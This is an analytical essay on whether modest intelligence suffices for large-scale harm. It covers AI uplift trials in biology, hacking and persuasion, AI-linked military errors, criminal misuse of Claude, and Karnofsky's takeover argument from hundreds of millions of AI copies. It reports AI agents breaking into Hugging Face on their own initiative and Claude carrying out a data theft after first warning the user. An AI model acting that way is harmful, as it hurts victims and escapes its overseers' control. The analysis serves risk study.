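People who think that large-scale harm requires high intelligence have a good reply to most of these cases, which is that the harm did take intelligence, but somebody had supplied it beforehand. NotPetya is their best example. Columbia SIPA (2022) reports that it combined two existing hacking tools. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed one, which was later stolen, and a French researcher had created the other in 2011. Slammer exploited a flaw that a professional security researcher had discovered, and Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, note that the worm's author borrowed code that was already public.

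The same is true of the accidents, since it took many skilled engineers to build a system that could make 4 million trades in 45 minutes. But the people who supplied the skill mostly had other purposes in mind:

| Case | Skill spent beforehand | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | None by any mind, but a long process of natural selection | Nothing |
| Morris worm | Morris's own, and that of the people who built the early internet | Apparently an experiment; communication between researchers |
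| Slammer | The discovery of the flaw, and published code | Finding and demonstrating a weakness |
| NotPetya | The NSA's tool, the French researcher's tool and the attackers' own work | Espionage, research and sabotage |
| Knight Capital | A very fast trading system | Carrying out customers' orders |
| CrowdStrike | A system for updating millions of computers within minutes | Protecting them from new attacks |

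The reply works least well for influenza, because evolution has no mind and doesn't solve problems in the sense that people do. If evolution counted as intelligent anyway, almost any harmful thing in nature would be a product of intelligence, and it would be hard to say what evidence could count against the claim that harm requires it. Unlike human attackers, evolution produced an enormous number of variants, nearly all of them failures, with nobody involved who might have given up. Pandemics therefore show that enough trial and error can take the place of intelligence, but not that a person of modest ability could start one deliberately. Aum Shinrikyo's experience suggests that doing so is hard.

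NotPetya is fairly weak evidence that modest intelligence suffices for large-scale harm. If the British and American governments are right, the attackers worked for a state with plenty of experts. The stolen tool saved them effort, but they still had to break into a software firm and combine several components into a working attack. An amateur with the same tool might have got nowhere. The Morris worm isn't much better evidence, since its author was a talented programmer who later became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The worm was harmful because of his lapse of judgement, but he needed skill to make it spread at all.

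Slammer is a harder case for the reply. Its author borrowed the difficult part and made mistakes in the rest, which suggests an ordinary competent programmer at best. This is only a reasonable guess, because nobody has publicly identified the author and most people couldn't write a working program that small.

The skilled engineers in these accidents contributed to the harm without realising it. Anyone could have missed a server or miscounted an input, but the better the engineers had made the system, the more damage such a trivial error could do. For example, fewer computers would have crashed if CrowdStrike had delivered updates more slowly.

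The person or program that acts at the moment of harm may therefore need very little ability, even when the whole chain of causes took a great deal. Whether to count the ability used earlier in the chain depends on the question. A historian explaining why a few lines of code could close airports has to include everyone who built the networks. But someone assessing who could do such a thing next year should take the networks as given and ask only how much skill the next person would still need.

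The skill an attacker needs can change suddenly. Developing the NSA's tool took skill, but after the theft other people could copy it for free without becoming any smarter. Defenders can also rely on work that skilled people have already done. Anyone who installed Microsoft's patch before January 2003 was safe from Slammer without understanding the flaw, and CrowdStrike has since added automatic checks for the kind of mismatch that caused its failure. The skill an attacker needs can therefore rise again, but only if people install the patches.

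## Trials of whether AI helps unskilled people do dangerous tasks

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, might supply some of the skill that Aum Shinrikyo's scientists lacked. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Researchers have begun to test whether novices can turn such answers into working experiments.

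### How an uplift trial works

Researchers measure uplift by randomly assigning novices to two groups, one with AI and the internet and the other with only the internet. Novices can already learn a lot from search engines, textbooks and video lessons, so researchers need to know how many would have succeeded without AI. Random assignment makes it unlikely that most of the gifted or hard-working people end up in the AI group.

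Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a proxy, a harmless task that requires similar skills. They also choose the main outcome before they see any results, because if they picked it afterwards from twenty outcomes, they could expect about one to look statistically significant even if AI made no difference.

A proxy task can make novices look more dangerous than they are, because volunteers get a stocked laboratory and work openly, whereas an attacker would have to find premises and materials in secret and then get the product to victims. It can also make novices look less dangerous than they are, because volunteers work fixed hours for a few weeks, while an attacker might spend years or recruit a friend with a biology degree.

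These errors don't necessarily distort the measured uplift, because a stocked laboratory improves the chances of both the group with AI and the group without it. The uplift is distorted only if AI would have helped more, or less, with the steps the trial left out than with the steps it included.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates and about half came from biological subjects, so they were not representative of the general public.

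The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they could try as often as they liked. Seventy-seven could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but not AI tools. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

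The main outcome, set in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so the result is no reason to think AI made people worse at the tasks.

With so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

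The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance by a quarter, made no difference, or more than doubled it. The estimated probability that AI helped at all is about 86%. A fivefold or tenfold improvement is very unlikely under the model, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. This analysis deserves less trust than the outcome they had set in advance, because they chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

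Even a modest gain per task might add up over a long project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three tasks, independently, the chance of completing all three would rise by a factor of

1.42³ ≈ 2.9

At the top of the interval, the factor would be about 18, but the trial gave no evidence of an effect that large. For the three core tasks together, the observed ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The multiplication also fails for easy tasks. In the internet group, 55% succeeded in growing cells, so AI could not have doubled that rate.

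AI did seem to help people make progress. In the AI group 69% succeeded in growing cells, a higher share than in the group without AI, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also did so about six days sooner, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. With more time, some of these people might have finished, but the extra progress would help an attacker only if he could keep working.

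Hong and colleagues also had scores for participants' nonverbal reasoning. Among people without AI, higher scorers had better odds of growing cells, with an odds ratio of 1.95. The ratio was similar in the AI group, at 1.84, so there is no sign that AI made up for weaker reasoning, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two ratios.

The five people who succeeded without AI had no teacher, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. A few novices can evidently learn this much from the internet when somebody else provides the laboratory and simplifies the tasks.

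### Unskilled hands or bad advice

The effect may have been small because the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they could watch somebody do the work. Over the weeks, people who had AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

But the models also gave a lot of wrong advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have noticed the errors, but a novice often can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

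Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used participants' notebooks and AI conversations to try to separate the two explanations. They concentrated on the DNA task, which began with a choice of materials that people could make entirely at a computer. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used the wrong ones in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The original analysis had instead suggested that manual skill was the obstacle, because 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task.

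That left 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded. Of the 48 who failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked. Some of them would probably have failed at the lab work anyway, and people who planned well may also have had better manual skills. Still, the reanalysis weakens the case that manual skill was the main obstacle. Better models can correct bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. But good advice would not have been enough for everyone, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed.

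Researchers disagree about how long the remaining barrier would delay a determined novice. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. Hong's results for growing cells support them, because far more novices succeeded without AI than the researchers had expected, but the full sequence proved much harder than experts had forecast. If Jia and colleagues are right, the barrier was lower than many people believed even before AI, so AI had less of it to remove.

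### Trials on paper

Novices gain much more from AI when the task is to answer questions or solve problems on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and just over 17% for people with AI, who therefore still got most answers wrong. The researchers report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high.

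On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts without it. The experts had at most half an hour per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. On several tests, AI alone scored higher than the people using it. On a molecular biology test, for example, AI alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%.

AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, for which both groups had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because the paper contained the information that participants would otherwise have had to find. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is uncertain. If their explanation is correct, some of AI's advantage on other tasks came from finding sources, which a persistent person might manage without AI.

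AI developers report some of these trials in system cards, which describe tests of a new model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Anthropic's Claude model with its safeguards removed. The institute listed no comparable trial by six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials showed that AI notably improved participants' performance and contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. In groups this small, however, one or two unusually able people can noticeably change the average.

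In 2026, Anthropic tested trained biologists who had help from Claude Mythos Preview. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party summary of the results, reports that their written protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures each, compared with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5 but did worse, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance. One critical failure can ruin an experiment, so going from six failures to four might improve a score considerably without producing a protocol that works.

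That is one reason AI helps novices more in written trials than in the laboratory. A written question also tells the novice what the problem is, while in a laboratory he has to notice that something looks odd and describe it well enough for the AI to help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a new test in November 2026, warned that tests built on images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. In a written trial the novice can also hand in the AI's answer as his own, but in the laboratory he still has to carry it out.

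No completed laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small written trial in which novices using its new model, Beam, scored lower than novices using an existing model, Kimi K3. This comparison helps show what releasing Beam would add to the AI already available, but not how much more either model helps novices than the internet alone does. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

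Laboratory trials are slow compared with the pace of new models. According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. METR also warns that such trials may understate what people could do in practice, because participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well and others can take months to build useful tools around a new model. In the 2025 trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine. Written tests are quicker, but *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of their tasks no longer provide useful information about AI's abilities.

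### Hacking

If manual work is what limits AI's help in biology, AI should help novices more with hacking, which people can do entirely at a computer. But there seems to be no published randomised trial of novices in cybersecurity. The closest studies concern capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one beginner and reports that AI tools made it easier to get started. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026), which analyses a contest that allowed AI, says it remains unclear how much AI improves performance at security tasks.

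Neither study can separate what AI contributed from what a beginner might have learned anyway. Nobody knows what criminals who used AI would have done without it, either. A trial might also be hard to interpret because AI systems can now carry out many hacking tasks by themselves, and if a novice only had to start the system, the trial would mostly measure the AI's ability.

### Persuasion

Persuasion takes no laboratory skill either, and the evidence on it is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They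 chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win cash prizes.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement compared with a neutral chat, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 |

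In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

This study tested something closer to replacing a person entirely than to uplift, because no novice used the AI. Someone with no gift for persuasion could have outdone a champion debater by letting the AI write every message. The AI needed suitable instructions, which the researchers based on earlier studies of what persuades people, but anyone could copy the instructions.

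AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion tended to increase with the number of factual claims, and false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

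The effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's average effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In the charity experiment, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The original conversations also lasted a median of 14 minutes, with people who had agreed to take part. A propagandist would have to get that much attention from strangers, perhaps repeatedly, and being persuasive doesn't give him access to them. Even if he changed their opinions, that alone would not be large-scale harm.

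### Which skills AI replaces

AI replaces skill most fully when its output is the finished product, as with a persuasive message or an answer to a biology question. The user then needs to do little more than ask, and may do worse by interfering. Mid-2025 models helped novices with parts of laboratory work, especially getting started and following a standard procedure, but did not clearly help them finish. Models from 2026 may do better, since much of the earlier advice was wrong, but finding out will require another laboratory trial.

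A large uplift may raise the danger by a smaller factor. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They may be wrong, but a smaller increase makes sense if would-be attackers also need materials, secrecy and the will to carry out an attack.

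*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that AI may help people with basic university training in biology more than it helps novices, because trained people can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In the system card for its Sonnet 5 model, Anthropic judged that the model gives limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but was less certain how much it might speed up the work of people with expertise. Trials of trained people have so far been paper exercises. If AI turned out to help trained people most, that would be a reason to worry about AI, but not evidence that modest ability is enough to cause large-scale harm, because they would be adding AI's skill to their own.

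## Harm observed from AI systems in use

Everyday use of AI systems has already harmed people, either when an institution relied on a fallible system as if it were authoritative or when a capable system did skilled work for someone who lacked the skill. AI agents that attack on their own initiative, as OpenAI's did when they broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, raise separate questions.

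For both patterns, it helps to ask whether the harm would have happened without AI and whether a more capable system would have prevented it. If a more capable system would have prevented it, the danger came partly from a lack of capability, and a rule that is stricter on more capable systems would have focused on the wrong systems.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives the Iranian state media's figure of 168 and notes that there is no final count.

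Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon investigation. In Bloomberg's account, the error began in an American database that still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch and playground markings by 2018.

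In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that reviewers looked at the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering changes by hand. Congress's auditors criticised its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020, but the replacement is years behind schedule.

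In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, planned the strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 data inputs and helps officers choose and rank targets. In earlier conflicts staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Planners entered the school site into Maven under its old classification, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

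Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, but The New Indian Express reports that they remained confident at every stage that it was a military site. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. The Pentagon had also cut the command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

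Several layers of review give much less protection when they all rely on the same information. Suppose four reviewers each have an even chance of noticing a mistake. If they check independently, it will get past all of them about 6% of the time. If they all trust the same database entry, they are no better than one reviewer, and the mistake will get through at least half the time. During the nuclear false alarms, officers could compare the computers' warning with radar, but the reviewers at Minab seem not to have used a separate source.

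Outdated images may not have been the whole problem. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that targeting officials had images seven years out of date. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the walls and the football pitch were already there, and someone checking whether the building was a school could presumably have seen that it was.

### How far AI was to blame

Palantir says it isn't responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't include.

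Former military officials cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people for the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. He wrote in March, about six months before Bloomberg's sources described an overreliance on Maven. Also in March, a Ukrainian drone developer said in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

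Palantir could be right that Maven worked as designed, and Bloomberg's sources could also be right that people relied on it too much. No published reporting shows that an AI system decided to attack the school, and the head of Central Command says that people make the final decisions. In the terms used earlier, Maven had no permission to launch anything. But if an officer skips a check because he assumes the software has done it, the lack of a warning from the software affects the decision, even if the rules require a person to make it.

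UN investigators explain the strike somewhat differently. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, they found that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and attacked without adequately verifying it. They called this reckless and more than negligent. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. If that intelligence prompted the strike, Maven's ranking may have mattered less than Bloomberg's sources imply, although the investigators and those sources both blame a failure to check.

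The Pentagon's findings might settle how much AI was to blame for the Iran school strike, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to withhold them until after the November elections at the earliest. Officials don't appear to have released the findings since. Until they do, any estimate of AI's share of the blame depends on what anonymous officials chose to tell reporters, and those officials may prefer to blame software or political appointees rather than colleagues.

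Similar mistakes have happened without modern AI. In 1991 American aircraft bombed a Baghdad shelter that planners had taken for a military command post, killing more than 400 civilians. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because databases had not recorded that the embassy had moved. The Minab compound had probably been on a target list for years, and the Guard's navy was a high priority, so a slower campaign might have hit the school too.

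AI may still have made such a mistake more likely by making a campaign of this size and speed practical. A rough formula for the expected number of wrong strikes is

N × e × (1 − c)

The expected number of wrong strikes is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of targets, *e* is the share of database entries that are wrong, and *c* is the chance that reviewers catch a wrong entry. With invented figures, 100 targets, a 1% error rate and reviewers who catch 90% of errors give 0.1 wrong strikes. If planners choose 1,000 targets and hurried reviewers catch only 70% of errors, the expected number is 3, which is thirty times as many with the same database error rate. Software can have this effect without being very intelligent, because it only has to produce lists faster than people can check them. Maven may not have had this effect, since the administration might have demanded the same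 number of targets without it and accepted even hastier reviews.

A more capable system could probably have prevented the strike if someone had assigned it to check the database for errors. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools have already caught some anomalies. But the larger problem was the lack of a second check, which would not have required a very capable system. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps, which ordinary software could do. A more capable system might even have made officers less likely to check targets themselves.

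### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. CNN reported this in September, citing four anonymous sources. The fullest summary is Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

An analyst at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii asked a chatbot about a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced the false conclusion that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Other officials treated it like any other report. According to two sources, aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at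 the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and called the operation off.

The rewriting probably mattered as much as the original error. A colleague who sees the answer on a chatbot's screen knows where it came from and may ask how the chatbot reached it. The same answer formatted as an intelligence report looks as if a trained person has weighed the sources. Readers normally rely on that format because writing such a report used to take enough work that someone had to think about the evidence. AI can now write one in seconds, so readers can no longer infer from the format that anyone has done so.

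One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about what China would have done. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product (Engadget, *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*). The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while Hindustan Times attributes it to the chatbot.

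The United States has made a similar error without a chatbot's help. In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The dispute caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting, which is some reason to doubt that boarding another ship would have led to war. AI seems to have sped up the error in 2026. Another of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

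A more capable chatbot would have been less likely to misread the manifest, but it wouldn't necessarily have made false reports rarer. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of such questions wrong, and analysts check 80% of its answers and catch every error in those. Then 2% of its answers become false reports. If a better chatbot is wrong only 2% of the time, but analysts trust it enough to stop checking, the figure is still 2%. Better systems reduce this kind of error only if people relax their checks more slowly than the systems improve.

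### Facebook's ranking system and the violence in Myanmar

Starting in August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. Some critics blame an AI system for part of the violence.

The system predicted which Facebook posts each user would react to, comment on or share, and ranked those near the top. It was good at this narrow task, but it couldn't distinguish rumours from facts or predict what a crowd might do after reading a rumour. Its influence came from its reach. Millions of people in Myanmar had come online within a few years, and the mission wrote in 2018 that for most of them, Facebook was the internet.

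The mission found that Facebook had been useful to people who wanted to spread hatred, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. It didn't find that Facebook had caused the killings, but called for an independent examination of how far posts and messages had led to violence. Amnesty International went further in 2022, arguing that the company's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya.

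Facebook, now called Meta, acknowledged in 2018 that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. It removed the accounts of senior army officers and hired more people who could read Burmese. In reply to Amnesty, it said it supported efforts to hold the army accountable and had given data to international investigators.

The effect of Facebook's ranking system is hard to separate from the effect of letting anyone post. Army officers in Myanmar ran fake pages to spread propaganda, and some of it would have reached readers however posts were ranked. The best evidence that ranking matters comes from Germany, where a Facebook researcher found in 2016 that the company's recommendations accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups. The figure, which the Wall Street Journal published in 2020, does not cover Myanmar or measure violence.

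The expulsion could have happened without Facebook, because the army had the guns, the soldiers and the intent. Army operations drove around 200,000 Rohingya out of the country in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, before the company existed. Deadly riots broke out in 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar was online. Facebook may have made the public more willing to support the expulsion, and some civilians more willing to join in, but nobody has measured by how much.

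The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that radio broadcasts calling for killing accounted for about 10% of participation in the Rwandan genocide. He compared otherwise similar villages whose reception differed because hills blocked the signal. If Facebook had been responsible for the same share of 10,000 deaths in Myanmar, that would be about 1,000 deaths. This hypothetical figure illustrates how a small contribution to a very large crime can itself be large-scale harm.

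A more capable system could have reduced the harm or made it worse, depending on which capability improved. A system that understood Burmese well could have found and removed calls for violence. Facebook badly needed one, since Reuters reported that only two of its reviewers spoke the language in early 2015. Better predictions of what people would share might have spread the hatred further, though a single capability score would count both changes as improvements.

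### Crimes by less skilled people using AI

The people using the systems at Minab and in Myanmar already had armed forces or a vast audience, whereas criminals often use AI to make up for a lack of skill. In August 2025 Anthropic published a threat report on misuse it had found on its own service. The report described one criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. It also described a ransomware seller in Britain who apparently couldn't have written the most difficult parts without help, and North Koreans who held programming jobs at American companies although many seemed unable to write code or professional English by themselves.

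In February 2026, Amazon's security staff described a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited technical ability that had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls, devices meant to protect networks, in over 55 countries. The attackers relied on weak passwords and exposed settings, and usually moved on when they met a well-defended network. AI let them attack many more victims but didn't enable them to defeat good defences.

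The breach of Mexican government agencies is more serious, if the reports are right. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, told Bloomberg that someone had used Claude between December 2025 and January 2026 to steal about 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records. Claude at first warned the user, but carried out thousands of commands when the user persisted. Anthropic banned the accounts. Some of the agencies said they had found no sign of a breach, and Gambit had a commercial interest in the story because it sells security services. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, so the case isn't evidence of what an unskilled person can do with AI.

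An attacker's youth can also be mistaken for lack of skill. In December 2025, Japanese police arrested a 17-year-old over a cyberattack on a chain of internet cafés that may have exposed the data of about 7 million customers. He had reportedly used ChatGPT, but he had also taught himself to program as a child and won a prize in a security contest.

| Case | Offender's own skill | What might have happened without AI |
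|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Unclear | Perhaps similar attacks on fewer victims |
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Apparently low | He could have resold other people's programs, but probably not written his own |
| North Korean job fraud, 2025 | Often low | Similar fraud by a smaller number of trained workers |
| Firewall break-ins, 2026 | Limited | Probably far fewer break-ins |
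| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Japanese internet cafés, 2025 | High for his age | Quite possibly the same attack |

The last column contains guesses, because nobody can observe what these people would have done without AI. Low-skilled criminals bought ready-made tools from better programmers before chatbots existed, so some of these people would have found help elsewhere.

These crimes support the claim that a capable machine can make an unskilled person more dangerous. They don't show that modest machine intelligence suffices for large-scale harm, because the machines were more than modestly capable at the tasks the crimes required. Claude could write working programs and navigate an unfamiliar network, which most people can't do. If the ransomware seller had used a much weaker model, he would probably have had nothing to sell.

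The harm was also fairly small. Even if all 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than the roughly $10 million value that American agencies place on preventing one death. This excludes repair costs and the distress of people whose private data was stolen, but these would have to be enormous to make the crimes comparable to the CrowdStrike failure. AI has not made the known attempts at physical violence very deadly either. Two men who set off explosions in the United States in 2025, one outside a hotel in Las Vegas and the other at a fertility clinic in California, had consulted chatbots beforehand. Each injured several people, but neither killed anyone except himself. The Las Vegas attacker was a special forces soldier, so he had training of his own.

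A more capable system would probably have made most of these crimes worse. It might have helped the firewall attackers break into the networks they gave up on. It might have been better at recognising that a user was lying about his purpose, but whether it refused would depend on how its developer had trained it and whether anyone was monitoring its use. Greater capability helps to prevent such crimes mainly when defenders have it too. The firewall owners could have protected themselves with better passwords and a second login check.

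Threat reports are a poor guide to how common such crimes are. Developers publish the cases they have caught and consider worth reporting, and they have reason to appear vigilant. A criminal who runs a freely available model on his own computer doesn't appear in these reports.

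## Arguments about autonomous AI no more able than people

In the crimes committed with AI so far, a person chose the victims and the AI did what the person asked. Many writers on AI risk worry more about autonomous AI, which might turn against people without being told to. They often assume that only AI far more intelligent than people would be a serious threat. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Others think that AI no more able than people would be dangerous enough if there were a great deal of it.

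### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He thinks the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence, though he takes seriously the usual case, in which a superintelligent AI manipulates people, hacks computers everywhere and invents weapons that no army can resist. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He sets aside why AIs would attack people and supposes that they cooperate to overthrow humanity.

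His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Drawing on a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

The computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. Karnofsky thinks the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to use them more efficiently, so that their number might soon reach billions.

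The estimate is sensitive to both assumptions. If running a copy took ten times as much computation, which is the report's central estimate, and training computation stayed the same, there would be only 32 million copies. But Karnofsky notes that using all of the report's central assumptions would give a higher figure than his, because training would also take more computation.

The copies are only partly an example of modest intelligence. Each would be no better than a competent professional in any one field, such as programming or chemistry, but no human is competent at every job that people can do from a computer. Karnofsky also suggests that the copies might have the skills of unusually well-paid people.

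How far numbers can replace superior intelligence depends on how easily the copies can divide up the work. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law for this:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here *N* is the number of equally able workers and *s* is the share of the work that has to happen in sequence. If *s* is 5%, a thousand workers finish about 19.6 times as fast as one, and 300 million finish 20 times as fast, so nearly all the extra copies would be useless. Research has this limit when each experiment has to wait for the result of the one before. But if the work is writing personal messages to millions of people, each extra copy would help almost as much as the first.

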